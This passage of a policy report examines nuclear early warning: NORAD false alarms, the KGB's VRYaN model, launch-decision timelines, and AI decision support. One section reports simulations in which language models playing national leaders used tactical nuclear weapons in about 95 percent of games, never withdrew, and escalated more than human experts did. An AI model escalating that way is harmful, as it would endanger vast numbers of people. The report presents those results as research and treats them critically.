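- **Off-site test facility:** NORAD built a separate copy of the 427M system in Colorado Springs for $16 million, and it began initial operations in September 1980.
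- **Alerting crews:** under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. According to NORAD's talking paper, SAC would wait for a NORAD confidence rating of medium or high, or for direct data from the sensors.

The repairs addressed different failures, and only one of them would have kept the simulated attack off the live system in November:

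| Repair | Simulated attack, November 1979 | Wrong digits, June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-checking codes | No effect, because the equipment transmitted the false data correctly | Would expose the error if the sender calculated them before the fault |
| New message format | No effect | Would remove the zeros that the chip had changed |
| Display of outgoing messages | Little effect, because NORAD's screen already showed the attack | Would show NORAD the false numbers |
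| Off-site test facility | Would keep test data away from live computers | No effect |
| Changed rule for alerting crews | Could limit the reaction while officers checked the sensors | Would probably keep the crews out of their aircraft |

The changed rule is the only repair that could have limited the reaction in both cases, because it did not depend on knowing how the error arose. However, SAC had alerted its crews on weak evidence because bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape, and checking the sensors first used up some of that time.

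Until the repairs were ready, NORAD used a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This protected NORAD from a repeat of the June fault, but the backup lacked some of the displays that officers used for detailed attack assessment.

### What GAO still found in 1985

In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress that NORAD had corrected the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alerts, but that "false events have not stopped". His unclassified testimony gives no number or description of them. Bruce Blair also wrote that warning failures continued after 1980, although they did not lead to alert measures. If he was right, the later errors were less convincing or the new procedures contained them better.

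Bowsher also found that NORAD and the other three command posts still processed data with different hardware and software, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) warns that such a disagreement could cause momentary confusion about the size of a real attack.

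The system was also hard to maintain. Missile warning, air defence and other functions ran as one program on the same processor, so a change to one could affect the others. Many changes took 18 to 24 months. Obsolete computers still controlled the link between the central processor and the displays. Their manufacturer no longer supplied parts, so NORAD made its own or took them from retired machines.

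In 1982 the Pentagon promised new computers by 1987, but by 1985 it expected them no earlier than 1992. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years of development, no phase of the five modernisation programmes was in operation. The military had fixed the faults of 1979 and 1980 within about a year, but it had not replaced the system that made such faults hard to find and slow to correct.

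### Whether the system worked

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly". The machines produced false information, but people judged it correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. The senators thought that sending crews to their aircraft had been prudent, and they stressed that senior leaders controlled the many steps between that and a nuclear attack. According to Time, Brown similarly assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

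In his earlier memo, Brown had called the situation "very serious" and written that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. A count of the alarms that officers correctly rejected would not measure this danger.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, sees the same events as signs of deeper faults in the command system's design. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. He adds that the outcome could have been worse if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Blair was concerned about the strategy around the computers, and argued that launch under attack weakened older safeguards, such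 as waiting for confirmation of an attack, once it became part of American war planning in the late 1970s.

A false alarm was unlikely to coincide with a real launch on any one night. In the first half of 1980, officers held a conference on a possible threat every 2.6 days on average. If these fell at random, the chance that one would begin during a given 32-minute alarm was a little under 1 percent. But a crisis would bring more exercises and higher readiness, and officers would be more inclined to believe a warning. The Soviet Union might also react to the American precautions. After the November alert, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether the two countries' alerts could set each other off, an unnamed American defense official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good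 as his own.

The senators are right that these incidents did not come close to war. No bomber left the ground, and no evidence suggests that anyone prepared an order to use nuclear weapons. GAO's 1981 claim that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis goes further than the recorded events support. Sagan has the stronger case on the system's design. NORAD had tested software on its live warning system, could not see the messages it sent, and failed to stop a known error from recurring three days after it first caused an alert. People caught the errors each time, but the June errors were unusually easy to catch.

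The senators partly recognised this. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had preceded it, and whether any checklist could cover every such case. They answered neither question.

### An error that looks right

If the multiplexer had sent every command post the same believable warning, such as six submarine-launched missiles with impact times that counted down normally, two of the three checks that exposed the June error would have failed. The numbers would have followed a logical pattern, and the screens would have agreed with each other. That agreement might even have persuaded officers that the warning was real, although all the screens would have been repeating one message from NORAD.

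The comparison with the sensors would still have worked, as it did in November 1979, when the false attack was both plausible and consistent. But it protects only against errors that arise after the direct lines branch off. The satellite station in Australia was part of a sensor system that fed all four command posts directly. If its test data had shown a convincing attack, the false missiles could have appeared on the direct displays as well as in NORAD's analysis, and all three checks would have failed. In the actual incident, the test team recognised the error, presumably because its members knew that a test was under way.

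Better engineering can also make the remaining errors more convincing. Brown told Carter that with the backup computer in use, all the command centres would receive the same information. This prevented confusion, but it also meant that a mistake in NORAD's analysis would look the same at every centre. As long as the command posts processed data differently, the same sensor data might have produced different counts at NORAD and SAC, so conflicting numbers did not reliably indicate a false alarm. An officer who had learned from June 1980 to distrust such conflicts could have dismissed a real attack.

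## Estimating whether an adversary intends to attack

Officers usually find out within half an hour whether a missile has been launched, but strategic warning concerns a decision that a foreign government may not have made yet. The government can hide its preparations, stage them as a bluff, or prepare and then change its mind. Software cannot measure intent directly, so it scores indirect signs such as troop movements, political speeches and economic statistics.

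Engineers can test a launch classifier on thousands of past launches and false tracks, but nobody has an example of a government deciding on a large nuclear missile attack. Years without an attack also provide little evidence about whether an estimate was right. If the chance of attack is 0.1 percent a year, the probability of 40 years without one is 96 percent. At 1 percent a year it is 67 percent, and at 5 percent a year it is still 13 percent. Forty years without an attack would count against the 5 percent estimate but do little to distinguish between the two lower ones. A year without an attack doesn't prove a particular warning false either, because the adversary may have planned an attack and then decided against it.

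### The KGB's computer model

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, tried to calculate such a score in the 1970s and 1980s. Much of the public description of its model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, later declassified in part. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, but censors removed many of the review's sources from the public version.

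The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and called it VRYaN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership body, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979.

The KGB's VRYaN program calculated the Soviet Union's total strength as a percentage of that of the United States. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo once a month.

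| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | Combined economic, military and political power of the United States |
| 70 | Soviet Union safe, with a desirable margin |
| 60 | Soviet Union safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | Soviet Union's calculated score in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

At first, some KGB officers expected technological progress to raise the Soviet score. It fell instead, and by 1984 it was five points above the critical threshold. The board gives no scores for the years in between, so it is unclear how fast the score fell or whether any single event caused the decline.

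If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One account in the board's report claims that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any such plan, or that anyone had tied the model to military operations. It was also unsure how much the score influenced the Politburo. Because almost all the leaders had trained as engineers, it suspected that a seemingly scientific number appealed to them.

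### A measure of weakness used as a warning

VRYaN calculated how close the United States was to decisive superiority over the Soviet Union, not whether it wanted to attack. KGB analysts assumed that an American government with that superiority might be inclined to attack. The warning depended on this assumption, which no data in the program could disprove. An accurate score of 39 would have shown that the Soviet Union was weak, and the analysts would have read it as a sign of danger.

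The score also depended on the weights. Suppose Soviet military power is 70 percent of American military power and the Soviet economy is 30 percent of the American one, though the real model had far more elements. If military power counts for three quarters of the total, the score is 60 and the country is safe. If it counts for one quarter, the score is 40 and the country is in critical danger. Analysts can normally choose weights by checking which ones predict past outcomes. The KGB had no nuclear attacks to check against, so it took its factors from the Second World War, in which the Soviet Union had relied mostly on tanks, infantry and factories.

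Those factors are a poor guide to whether anyone would start a nuclear war. The board thought the model would have shown that, after an American surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. That would have been a military disaster for the Soviet Union. But roughly 1,500 warheads would still have destroyed the United States, so an American president had good reason not to attack whether the score was 45 or 70.

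### How the collectors confirmed the premise

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told an agency conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He made signs of a nuclear attack the agency's top priority for intelligence collection. A special institute had until November to decide what officers abroad should look for, and some of those officers thought the requirements were badly designed because they were rushed.

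The officers received long lists of things to monitor, including the flow of money and gold on Wall Street, movements of jewellery and rare paintings, and activity at banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. By 1984/85 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, some concerning activity around the White House parking lot, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing new. None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief Moscow was mistaken. They kept sending alarming material because Moscow asked for it. London once reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on Moscow's list of warning signs, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

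The reports went into the database selectively and without context, so they tended to support what headquarters already feared. The board describes a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports, which made them more anxious. Even accurate reports could feed this cycle. There had been a blood drive in London, for example, but headquarters could not tell whether this was unusual because it did not know how many Britain held in an ordinary month.

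Suppose each of the 292 indicators has a 5 percent chance of appearing in any two-week period for innocent reasons. Headquarters would then receive about 15 false signs of war every two weeks. If preparations for an attack doubled each indicator's chance of appearing, the total would rise to about 29. Analysts could notice the change only if they had recorded the usual number in quiet periods. Even then, a large military exercise might raise the count just as much, because many indicators would appear together.

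Some KGB officers understood part of this problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records an August 1984 briefing by Major General Shapkin of the KGB to the Stasi, the East German security service. (The KGB used the names RYaN and VRYaN for the wider intelligence effort as well as the computer model.) Shapkin warned the Stasi not to let a large number of indicators deceive them. About a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack by surprise might produce few visible preparations. He wanted the list of indicators to include only steps an attacker could not skip.

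His argument undermines any score that adds up signs of attack. An exercise or a political crisis produces many of them, while a well-concealed surprise attack could produce almost none, so the highest scores might come when no attack was planned. Shapkin's shorter list would help, but the most important step was a political decision, which a few people could make in private. He therefore put the main effort into discovering that decision through agents and stolen documents, and used the indicators as a substitute where neither was available.

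### What historians dispute

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. During the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Moscow told its intelligence stations in Western Europe to check for signs of an impending strike. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack, but conceded that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

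Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise concealed an attack or considered striking first. In his view, RYaN was then "little more than a fledgling research and development project" and could not have raised an alarm. He also quotes Andropov telling the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Andropov had told the KGB conference something much more alarming weeks earlier, so his private remarks do not settle what he believed.

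The Stasi note strongly supports Miles's account of the RYaN apparatus. The KGB set up its central RYaN division only in July 1984, eight months after Able Archer, and gave it 50 of the 300 posts allotted to the whole effort. Shapkin described the indicator list as unfinished and the division's structure as tentative, and he was still warning the East Germans about what could go wrong with such computer projects.

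Unredacted (2014), a blog of the National Security Archive, uses the same papers to argue that RYaN increased the danger of war. It reads their phrase "clear-headedness about the entire RYaN complex" as a hint of worry. But in Wolf's note the phrase describes what the new division's staff would need to learn, and Shapkin does not complain that anyone lacked it. The blood-donor report is better evidence that RYaN increased the danger of war.

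The two sides disagree less about the computer than they seem to, because a program that compared national strength could have been running since 1979 while the system for gathering and processing indicators was still being built. The board does not claim that the program detected an attack in November 1983. According to the Wilson Center, most of the Stasi and KGB papers in Berlin do not mention Able Archer. The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviet fear was both real and propaganda.

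The evidence for the main claims about VRYaN varies widely:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The KGB ordered its stations to look for preparations for a nuclear attack | KGB instructions that the defector Oleg Gordievsky passed to Britain; Stasi records |
| The KGB created a central RYaN division in July 1984 | Stasi note of a KGB briefing |
| The model put Soviet power at 45 percent in 1984 | Sources that censors removed from the board's report |
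| Collectors' reports made leaders more afraid | The board's inference, largely from accounts of the London station |
| The score influenced Politburo decisions | Not established |

### Keeping several explanations open

American analysts also estimated Soviet intentions, and in May and August 1984 they told the president they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war. The board objected more to the analysts' certainty than to their conclusion, because they had little intelligence on what Soviet leaders thought.

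It proposed listing the plausible explanations and weighting each by how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts in 1984 had put the chance that the Soviet statements were propaganda at 60 percent, that they served an internal power struggle at 25 percent, and that the fear was genuine at 15 percent. If wrongly rejecting either of the first two does 1 unit of harm and wrongly rejecting the third does 100, the expected harms are 0.6, 0.25 and 15, so the least likely explanation deserves the most attention. These numbers are invented, and the harms are as hard to estimate as the probabilities.

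The method favoured caution here because the sensible response to a frightened Soviet Union was to hold less provocative exercises, which would have done little harm even if unnecessary. Soviet analysts applying the same two weights might have reached a dangerous answer, since wrongly dismissing an American attack would have been catastrophic. They would have needed a third weight for the harm of acting on a false warning. Software that reports only a probability leaves out both harms, while a rating of "high risk" alone combines them in a way that no officer can check.

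### The Pentagon's 2026 project

The Pentagon is seeking software that would draw on some of the same kinds of evidence. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with a deadline of 24 September 2026, covers the five-second alerts described earlier. The unit wants a system that combines radar, satellite imagery and live video with classified intelligence reports. The software should assign events to "specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns" and find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss.

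Bidders must show what their products can do in an unclassified test environment, and a successful prototype could lead directly to a production contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). Peck reports that bidders should show their products can detect, characterise and attribute events faster and more accurately than existing systems. Performance on all three tasks can be checked after the event. Predictions of what an adversary will do can also be checked if they concern something frequent, such as satellite manoeuvres. Predictions of a nuclear attack would have no results to be checked against, and good performance on satellites would not be a substitute.

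The request includes some protections that VRYaN lacked. The software must show the reasoning behind its results, its confidence level and the sources of its data, and the government must receive documentation of the training and test data. An analyst could then trace an alert to a blood drive and dismiss it. But the Defense Innovation Unit also wants the results to feed automated command-and-control processes, and an analyst would need more than five seconds to trace an alert.

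It also proposes that the software continuously update its models of weapons' performance. A threat rating could then rise overnight because a model had changed, even if the adversary had done nothing. Engineers could reveal this by running the previous day's data through the updated model and displaying the new rating beside the original.

The published request describes what the Pentagon wants to buy. The idea that such software would rate another state's intention to start a nuclear war is an inference from the words "predictive" and "intelligence reports". The software resembles VRYaN only in part, because most of the requested work is tracking and identification.

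### Acting before a launch

Military planners call action against a missile before it leaves the ground "left of launch", because it falls to the left of the launch on a timeline. Examples are a cyberattack on the missile's control system or a strike on its launcher. AI might help with two tasks this involves. The first is finding a mobile launcher in satellite images, a recognition problem with plenty of examples, where a later image or an aircraft can confirm the answer. The second is estimating whether the launcher's crew is about to receive an order to fire, which is the same problem the KGB failed to solve.

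Better images help much less with estimating intent, because a state that fears an attack behaves much like a state that plans one. Both move launchers out of their bases, load weapons and send submarines to sea. For example, the board thought the secret Soviet measures in 1983 were either preparations for a pre-emptive attack or an attempt to keep a minimum ability to retaliate without provoking anyone.

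Suppose a state that plans to attack has a 90 percent chance of dispersing its launchers, and a state that fears being attacked has an 80 percent chance. Seeing the launchers disperse then raises the odds that the state is planning an attack rather than fearing one by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.9 ÷ 0.8). Software that detected every launcher perfectly would not raise that factor, but it would show an officer more movements in more detail, which the officer could easily mistake for stronger evidence.

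Acting on the estimate can also make it look correct. If an adversary discovers an intrusion into its missile controls, it has reason to disperse more launchers, which the software would count as further preparation for an attack. If a strike destroys the missiles, nobody can learn whether their owner would have fired them. Even a successful use of left-of-launch warning would therefore not provide a verified case for judging its accuracy. The claim that AI could make such warning reliable is based on how well it finds objects, but intentions must still be inferred from those objects.

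### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can read speeches and intelligence reports, not just numbers, so they seem better suited than a weighted database to judging intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders in invented nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the 21 games, but large strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, and threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

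Payne's games had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with simulated responses from language models. The models were older than Payne's, and the scenario was a fictional crisis between the United States and China that did not centre on nuclear weapons. The experts and the models broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly on individual actions. The models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably.

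These results are a good reason not to let a language model recommend actions in a crisis without close supervision. They are weaker evidence about how often a model would escalate in reality, because there were only 21 games and the designer decides which moves are available. A model may also act differently in a game than it would in a real crisis, as many human players do.

These games don't measure warning accuracy, because they all began with a crisis, whereas a warning system spends nearly all its time watching states that are not about to attack. A test of warning would give the model hundreds of files on exercises, bluffs and ordinary tensions, with a few real preparations for attack among them, and count the false alarms and misses. Payne's models had to anticipate their opponents' moves, and researchers can check those forecasts against what the opponents did next. But each opponent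 was another language model, so a correct forecast shows only that one model can predict another.

Historical cases would make a more realistic test, but the famous ones are probably in a model's training data. A model asked to assess the evidence from November 1983 may recognise Able Archer and recall that no attack followed. Researchers could change the names and dates, but the model might still recognise the pattern, and none of the cases would include real preparations for a nuclear attack.

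### Fabricated media as evidence

A fabricated video can enter an assessment of intentions through the same channels as a genuine one, though it cannot make a missile appear on radar. In March 1984 the KGB's London station sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England. The information came from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. KGB stations usually left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from an agent's report. Both stories were apparently real, but invented ones could have reached Moscow the same way.

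A forger today might post a video of missile launchers leaving a base, or a recording of a defence minister ordering a mobilisation. News sites repeat it, an agent hears about it from a contact, and an analyst includes it in a summary. Software that reads all of these could count one forgery as several independent reports. If each of three independent reports makes an attack five times as likely, together they multiply the odds by 125. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability of an attack rises to about 11 percent. If all three reports come from one video, the odds should rise fivefold at most, to a probability of about 0.5 percent, and they should not rise if the video is fake.

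A record of each item's origin, which the Defense Innovation Unit requires, would help the software find such duplicates but would not establish that the original was genuine. Programs that detect fabricated media have false positives and misses, and one that flags too much could discard a real recording of a real order. It is safer to give more weight to signs that are hard to fake, such as 20 submarines going to sea, than to signs that are easy to fake, such as a picture of a car park full of officials' cars at midnight.

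Overestimating an adversary's intent to attack can also change how leaders interpret sensor warnings. As the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, a confirmed missile alert is far more convincing to leaders who already expect an attack. A forgery that raised their expectations would therefore make the next false alarm more convincing, even if the satellites and radars worked as before.

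## Preparing responses and launch options within minutes

When officers judge that a warning may be real, they start preparing before anyone has decided to retaliate. They protect the forces that an attack would hit first, as when Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980. They also connect the president to a conference, present a set of options and wait for an order. Time spent on one task can leave less for another, because the president may have to board an aircraft or reach a bunker during the briefing.

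### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline of the U.S. response to a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote the timeline, and Global Zero published it. Wright and Fetter (2026) base their timeline in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* on Blair's, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

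Public descriptions of a submarine attack are less detailed. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, an article by Blair, gives a flight time of 15 minutes from submarines deployed close to the United States. The submarine column in the table is therefore calculated. It keeps the times for a land-based missile attack up to the first report, assumes warheads reach the missile silos at minute 15, and counts back using Blair's durations for the final steps.

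| Step | Land-based attack (minutes after launch) | Submarine attack (calculated) | Source for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the exhaust | 1 | 1 | Blair |
| Warning teams determine launch site, booster type and ascent | 1–4 | 1–4 | Wright and Fetter |
| NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence | 4 | 4 | Blair |
| Officers reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | 4–5, shared with briefing and deliberation | Blair |
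| STRATCOM's commander explains the options and recommends one | 9–10 | Within the same minute | Blair |
| Radars detect the missiles; computers update the predicted targets | 10–15 | Not known | Blair |
| President deliberates | 10–17 | Within the same minute | Blair |
| President names an option and proves identity with a code | 17–17.5 | 5–5.5 | Blair |
| Pentagon composes and sends the order | 18–20 | 6–8 | Blair |
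| Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles | 20–22 | 8–10 | Blair |
| Missiles leave the silos | 22–27 | 10–15 | Blair |
| Warheads begin to explode | 27–30 | 15 | Blair; Arms Control Association |

The president has up to seven minutes to deliberate in the land-based case, but in the submarine case officers would have one minute to reach the president, give the briefing and obtain a decision. Blair said in BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017) that a briefing during an attack might last no longer than half a minute. A briefing of that length would leave half a minute for judgement, even if an officer reached the president instantly. A president who accepted that only the first few missiles would escape could take five minutes longer. Incoming missiles might take a little longer to reach the silos, which lie far inland, but not to reach Washington.

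Estimates of how long the president would have to decide in a land-based missile attack range from two minutes to ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best. Blair gave BloombergQuint a maximum of six, while The Japan Times (2017) reports his maximum as ten. The figures may differ partly because they count from different starting points. According to Wright and Fetter, current doctrine permits launching silo-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. In Blair's timeline, the radars might not detect it until minute 15, which would leave two minutes to decide after the warning is confirmed.

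A weapon that flies partway around the Earth in low orbit would shorten the timeline again. Wright and Fetter estimate it could arrive after about 20 minutes and that radar would detect it only at minute 15. With Blair's times for the final steps, the first missiles would leave their silos as the warheads arrived if the order were given at the moment of detection. If the attacker disguised the weapon as a satellite, the first warning might be the rocket burn that sends it down, which could come as little as a minute and a half before impact. Wright and Fetter think a state would consider such an attack only if it believed an American nuclear strike was already likely.

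### Why launch under attack makes early errors costly

Launch under attack is urgent mainly because the silo missiles have to leave before the warheads arrive. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded. Bombers based in the United States begin their attacks 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. A president who waited could lose many of the silo missiles, but submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate.

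If nobody launches, officers who mistake a harmless heat signal for a missile can still discover the error at minute 40, when no warheads have arrived. If the plan is to launch under attack, they have until about minute 17. By then the error has already affected the predicted targets, the list of options and the commander's recommendation. In November 1979, NORAD needed eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. On Blair's schedule, the briefing on launch options would have begun a minute later. Lewis adds that nobody can cancel the launch order if the warning proves false.

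A simple comparison shows how certain a president would need to be. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *G* the benefit of firing the silo missiles before warheads destroy them, and *H* the harm of firing them at a country that has not attacked. Launching does more good than harm only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means:

p > H / (G + H)

If *H* is 50 times *G*, the president needs to be more than 98 percent certain of an attack to justify a launch. In the earlier crisis example, agreement between two independent sensors raised the probability of an attack to 79 percent. That would justify a launch only if *H* were less than four times *G*, but *H* includes the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

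Supporters of launch under attack can object that the formula leaves out deterrence, since an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to strike them. This is a good argument for having the option, but not for using it on a doubtful warning. In his article for the Arms Control Association, Blair warned that a president could nonetheless become "hostage to the protocol" and hastily order retaliation for a false alarm.

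### Documented and proposed software

Public sources describe software at several points in this process. Computers update the predicted impact areas, as the table shows. Planners prepare the options in advance. The Pentagon's order is about half the length of a tweet because the plan already specifies the targets. It contains the launch time, the chosen option, the codes that unlock the weapons and the codes that prove the order is genuine. Crews aim their missiles according to the president's chosen plan, and the missiles then leave the silos in a preprogrammed sequence.

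Even sending such a short message can go wrong. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He does not explain whether a person or a program caused the mistake, or how the staff caught it.

Some proposals go further. Saltini and colleagues describe decision support that would help commanders quickly weigh the risks and benefits of different courses of action. AI would also update the target list during a crisis. For example, if sensors detected another missile launch, the software could move some targets up the list and change the response options to match. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, more modestly recommends better displays of critical information to accompany the voice conference.

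None of these sources documents software that ranks nuclear options for a president or writes new ones. Planners and lawyers can now examine a prepared option for months and correct its mistakes. If software generated an option at minute 8, they would have only a minute to do this before it reached the president at minute 9.

### How a list of options shapes the decision

The president alone makes the decision, but other people choose what goes into the briefing. According to Blair, STRATCOM's commander presents the options and recommends one, and the other advisers listen in silence unless the president asks for their views. Some advisers may not join the call in time. If the briefing lasts half a minute and covers three options, each gets an average of ten seconds.

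Suppose software ranks the options by a score equal to the percentage of enemy targets destroyed minus *k* points for each million deaths. Option A destroys 80 percent of the targets and kills 10 million people. Option B destroys 50 percent and kills 2 million.

| Option | Score if *k* = 2 | Score if *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 |
| B | 46 | 40 |
| Wait for better evidence | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are invented. The order of A and B depends entirely on *k*, which an engineer or planner chose long before the crisis. Waiting comes last in both columns because the formula assigns no value to avoiding a war over a false alarm. If the display has room for only two options, waiting is left off, and a president who picks the first option follows a preference that someone else built into the software.

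The description of each option also matters. A display could accurately describe option A as destroying 80 percent of the enemy's remaining missiles or as killing 10 million people. In Blair's account, the briefing on consequences deals mainly with civilian casualties in Russia, so software that put military results first would change the emphasis without changing any data.

Chambers and colleagues insist that the process should not pressure a president to decide, and that a president can always choose not to use nuclear weapons. To reflect this, designers could make the display always list the option to wait, along with the forces that waiting would put at risk and the time of the next radar report. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. A biased list of options could skew the decision even though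 a person would still give the order.

### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that faster analysis gives leaders more time to think. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that highly automated data processing could help leaders understand a confusing situation and give them more time, which might make nuclear escalation less likely. Chambers and colleagues expect earlier recognition of a threat to leave more time to develop options and consult advisers.

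Blair's timeline gives a rough limit to this benefit. Software could shorten the analysis between minutes 1 and 4 and the writing of the order between minutes 18 and 20. If both became instantaneous, the president would have 12 minutes instead of 7. The extra five minutes would matter much more in the submarine case, where the president would have six minutes instead of one.

The real saving would be smaller. Software still cannot predict a Russian missile's target until its motor stops, which takes four to seven minutes, and it cannot make radar detect the missile any sooner. If the radars confirm the attack at minute 15, faster analysis of the satellite data does not extend the two minutes that remain. It would only give the president longer to consider an unconfirmed warning. Reaching the president and the advisers may also take five minutes, depending mostly on where they are.

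The minutes that software saves may not give leaders longer to deliberate. Once a warning centre can deliver its assessment at minute 2, planners may expect an earlier decision so that more missiles can be launched before they are hit. Saltini and colleagues report that STRATCOM regards AI as a way to preserve its advantage through quicker decisions, which is different from allowing more deliberation. The opponent can use the same technology. Horowitz and colleagues warn that faster conventional warfare could make a state fear losing its nuclear forces, and that it might then automate more of its launch process, raise its alert level or give commanders in the field more authority.

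*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same concern, suggesting that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, but it also notes that AI might make more rational decisions. Neither work measures how much an opponent would speed up. The claim that AI gives leaders more time is therefore plausible for a single warning centre whose procedures and opponents stay the same, but much weaker when two rivals both adopt AI.

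Governments can also gain time by changing their forces or doctrine. If the United States gave up launch under attack, the president would no longer face the deadline at minute 17 and could wait for explosions or proof of a false alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has presented "de-alerting" (making missiles slower to launch) as a way to maximise presidential decision time. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) traces the long dispute between advocates of such steps and those who think prompt launch supports deterrence.

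Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option of prompt launch to preserve deterrence. Without it, they argue, the president would have one fewer option in extreme circumstances, and adversaries would know that. They prefer to make forces and communications more likely to survive an attack, so that a president can take longer to decide. Wright and Fetter suggest moving a presidential successor to a secure place during a severe crisis and briefing that person on planned responses.

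The dispute depends largely on whether command would survive a first strike. Wright and Fetter find it extremely hard to imagine an attack that would destroy most American nuclear forces, but they say there are few key command targets. A president who trusted that a successor could still give orders would lose little by waiting. Protecting that ability could therefore add hours to the time available for a decision, compared with a few minutes at best from faster software.

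### Perimeter, the nearest case to delegated launch

The Soviet Union had the same fear of losing its leaders and built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. It reportedly entered service in 1985. In most accounts it stays switched off in peacetime. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, call it semi-autonomous. The reported sequence is:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis.
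2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether its communications link to the leadership still works.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are dead too and passes launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

That officer could then fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to missiles across the country. Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, added another safeguard. If the link still worked and no more signs of attack appeared for some time, probably 15 minutes to an hour, Perimeter would shut down.

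In this version, software judges whether a nuclear attack has occurred and whether the leaders can still respond, while people switch the system on and decide whether to launch. But former Soviet officials gave contradictory accounts of it in the early 1990s. One general described a system that would launch all missiles automatically once activated. Another said the military had considered automatic triggers and rejected them as too dangerous. A third official confirmed that the system was operational but said people had to activate it. More recent accounts mostly support a human role in the launch. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still worked, but outsiders cannot verify its sensors, its thresholds or what the duty officers may refuse to do.

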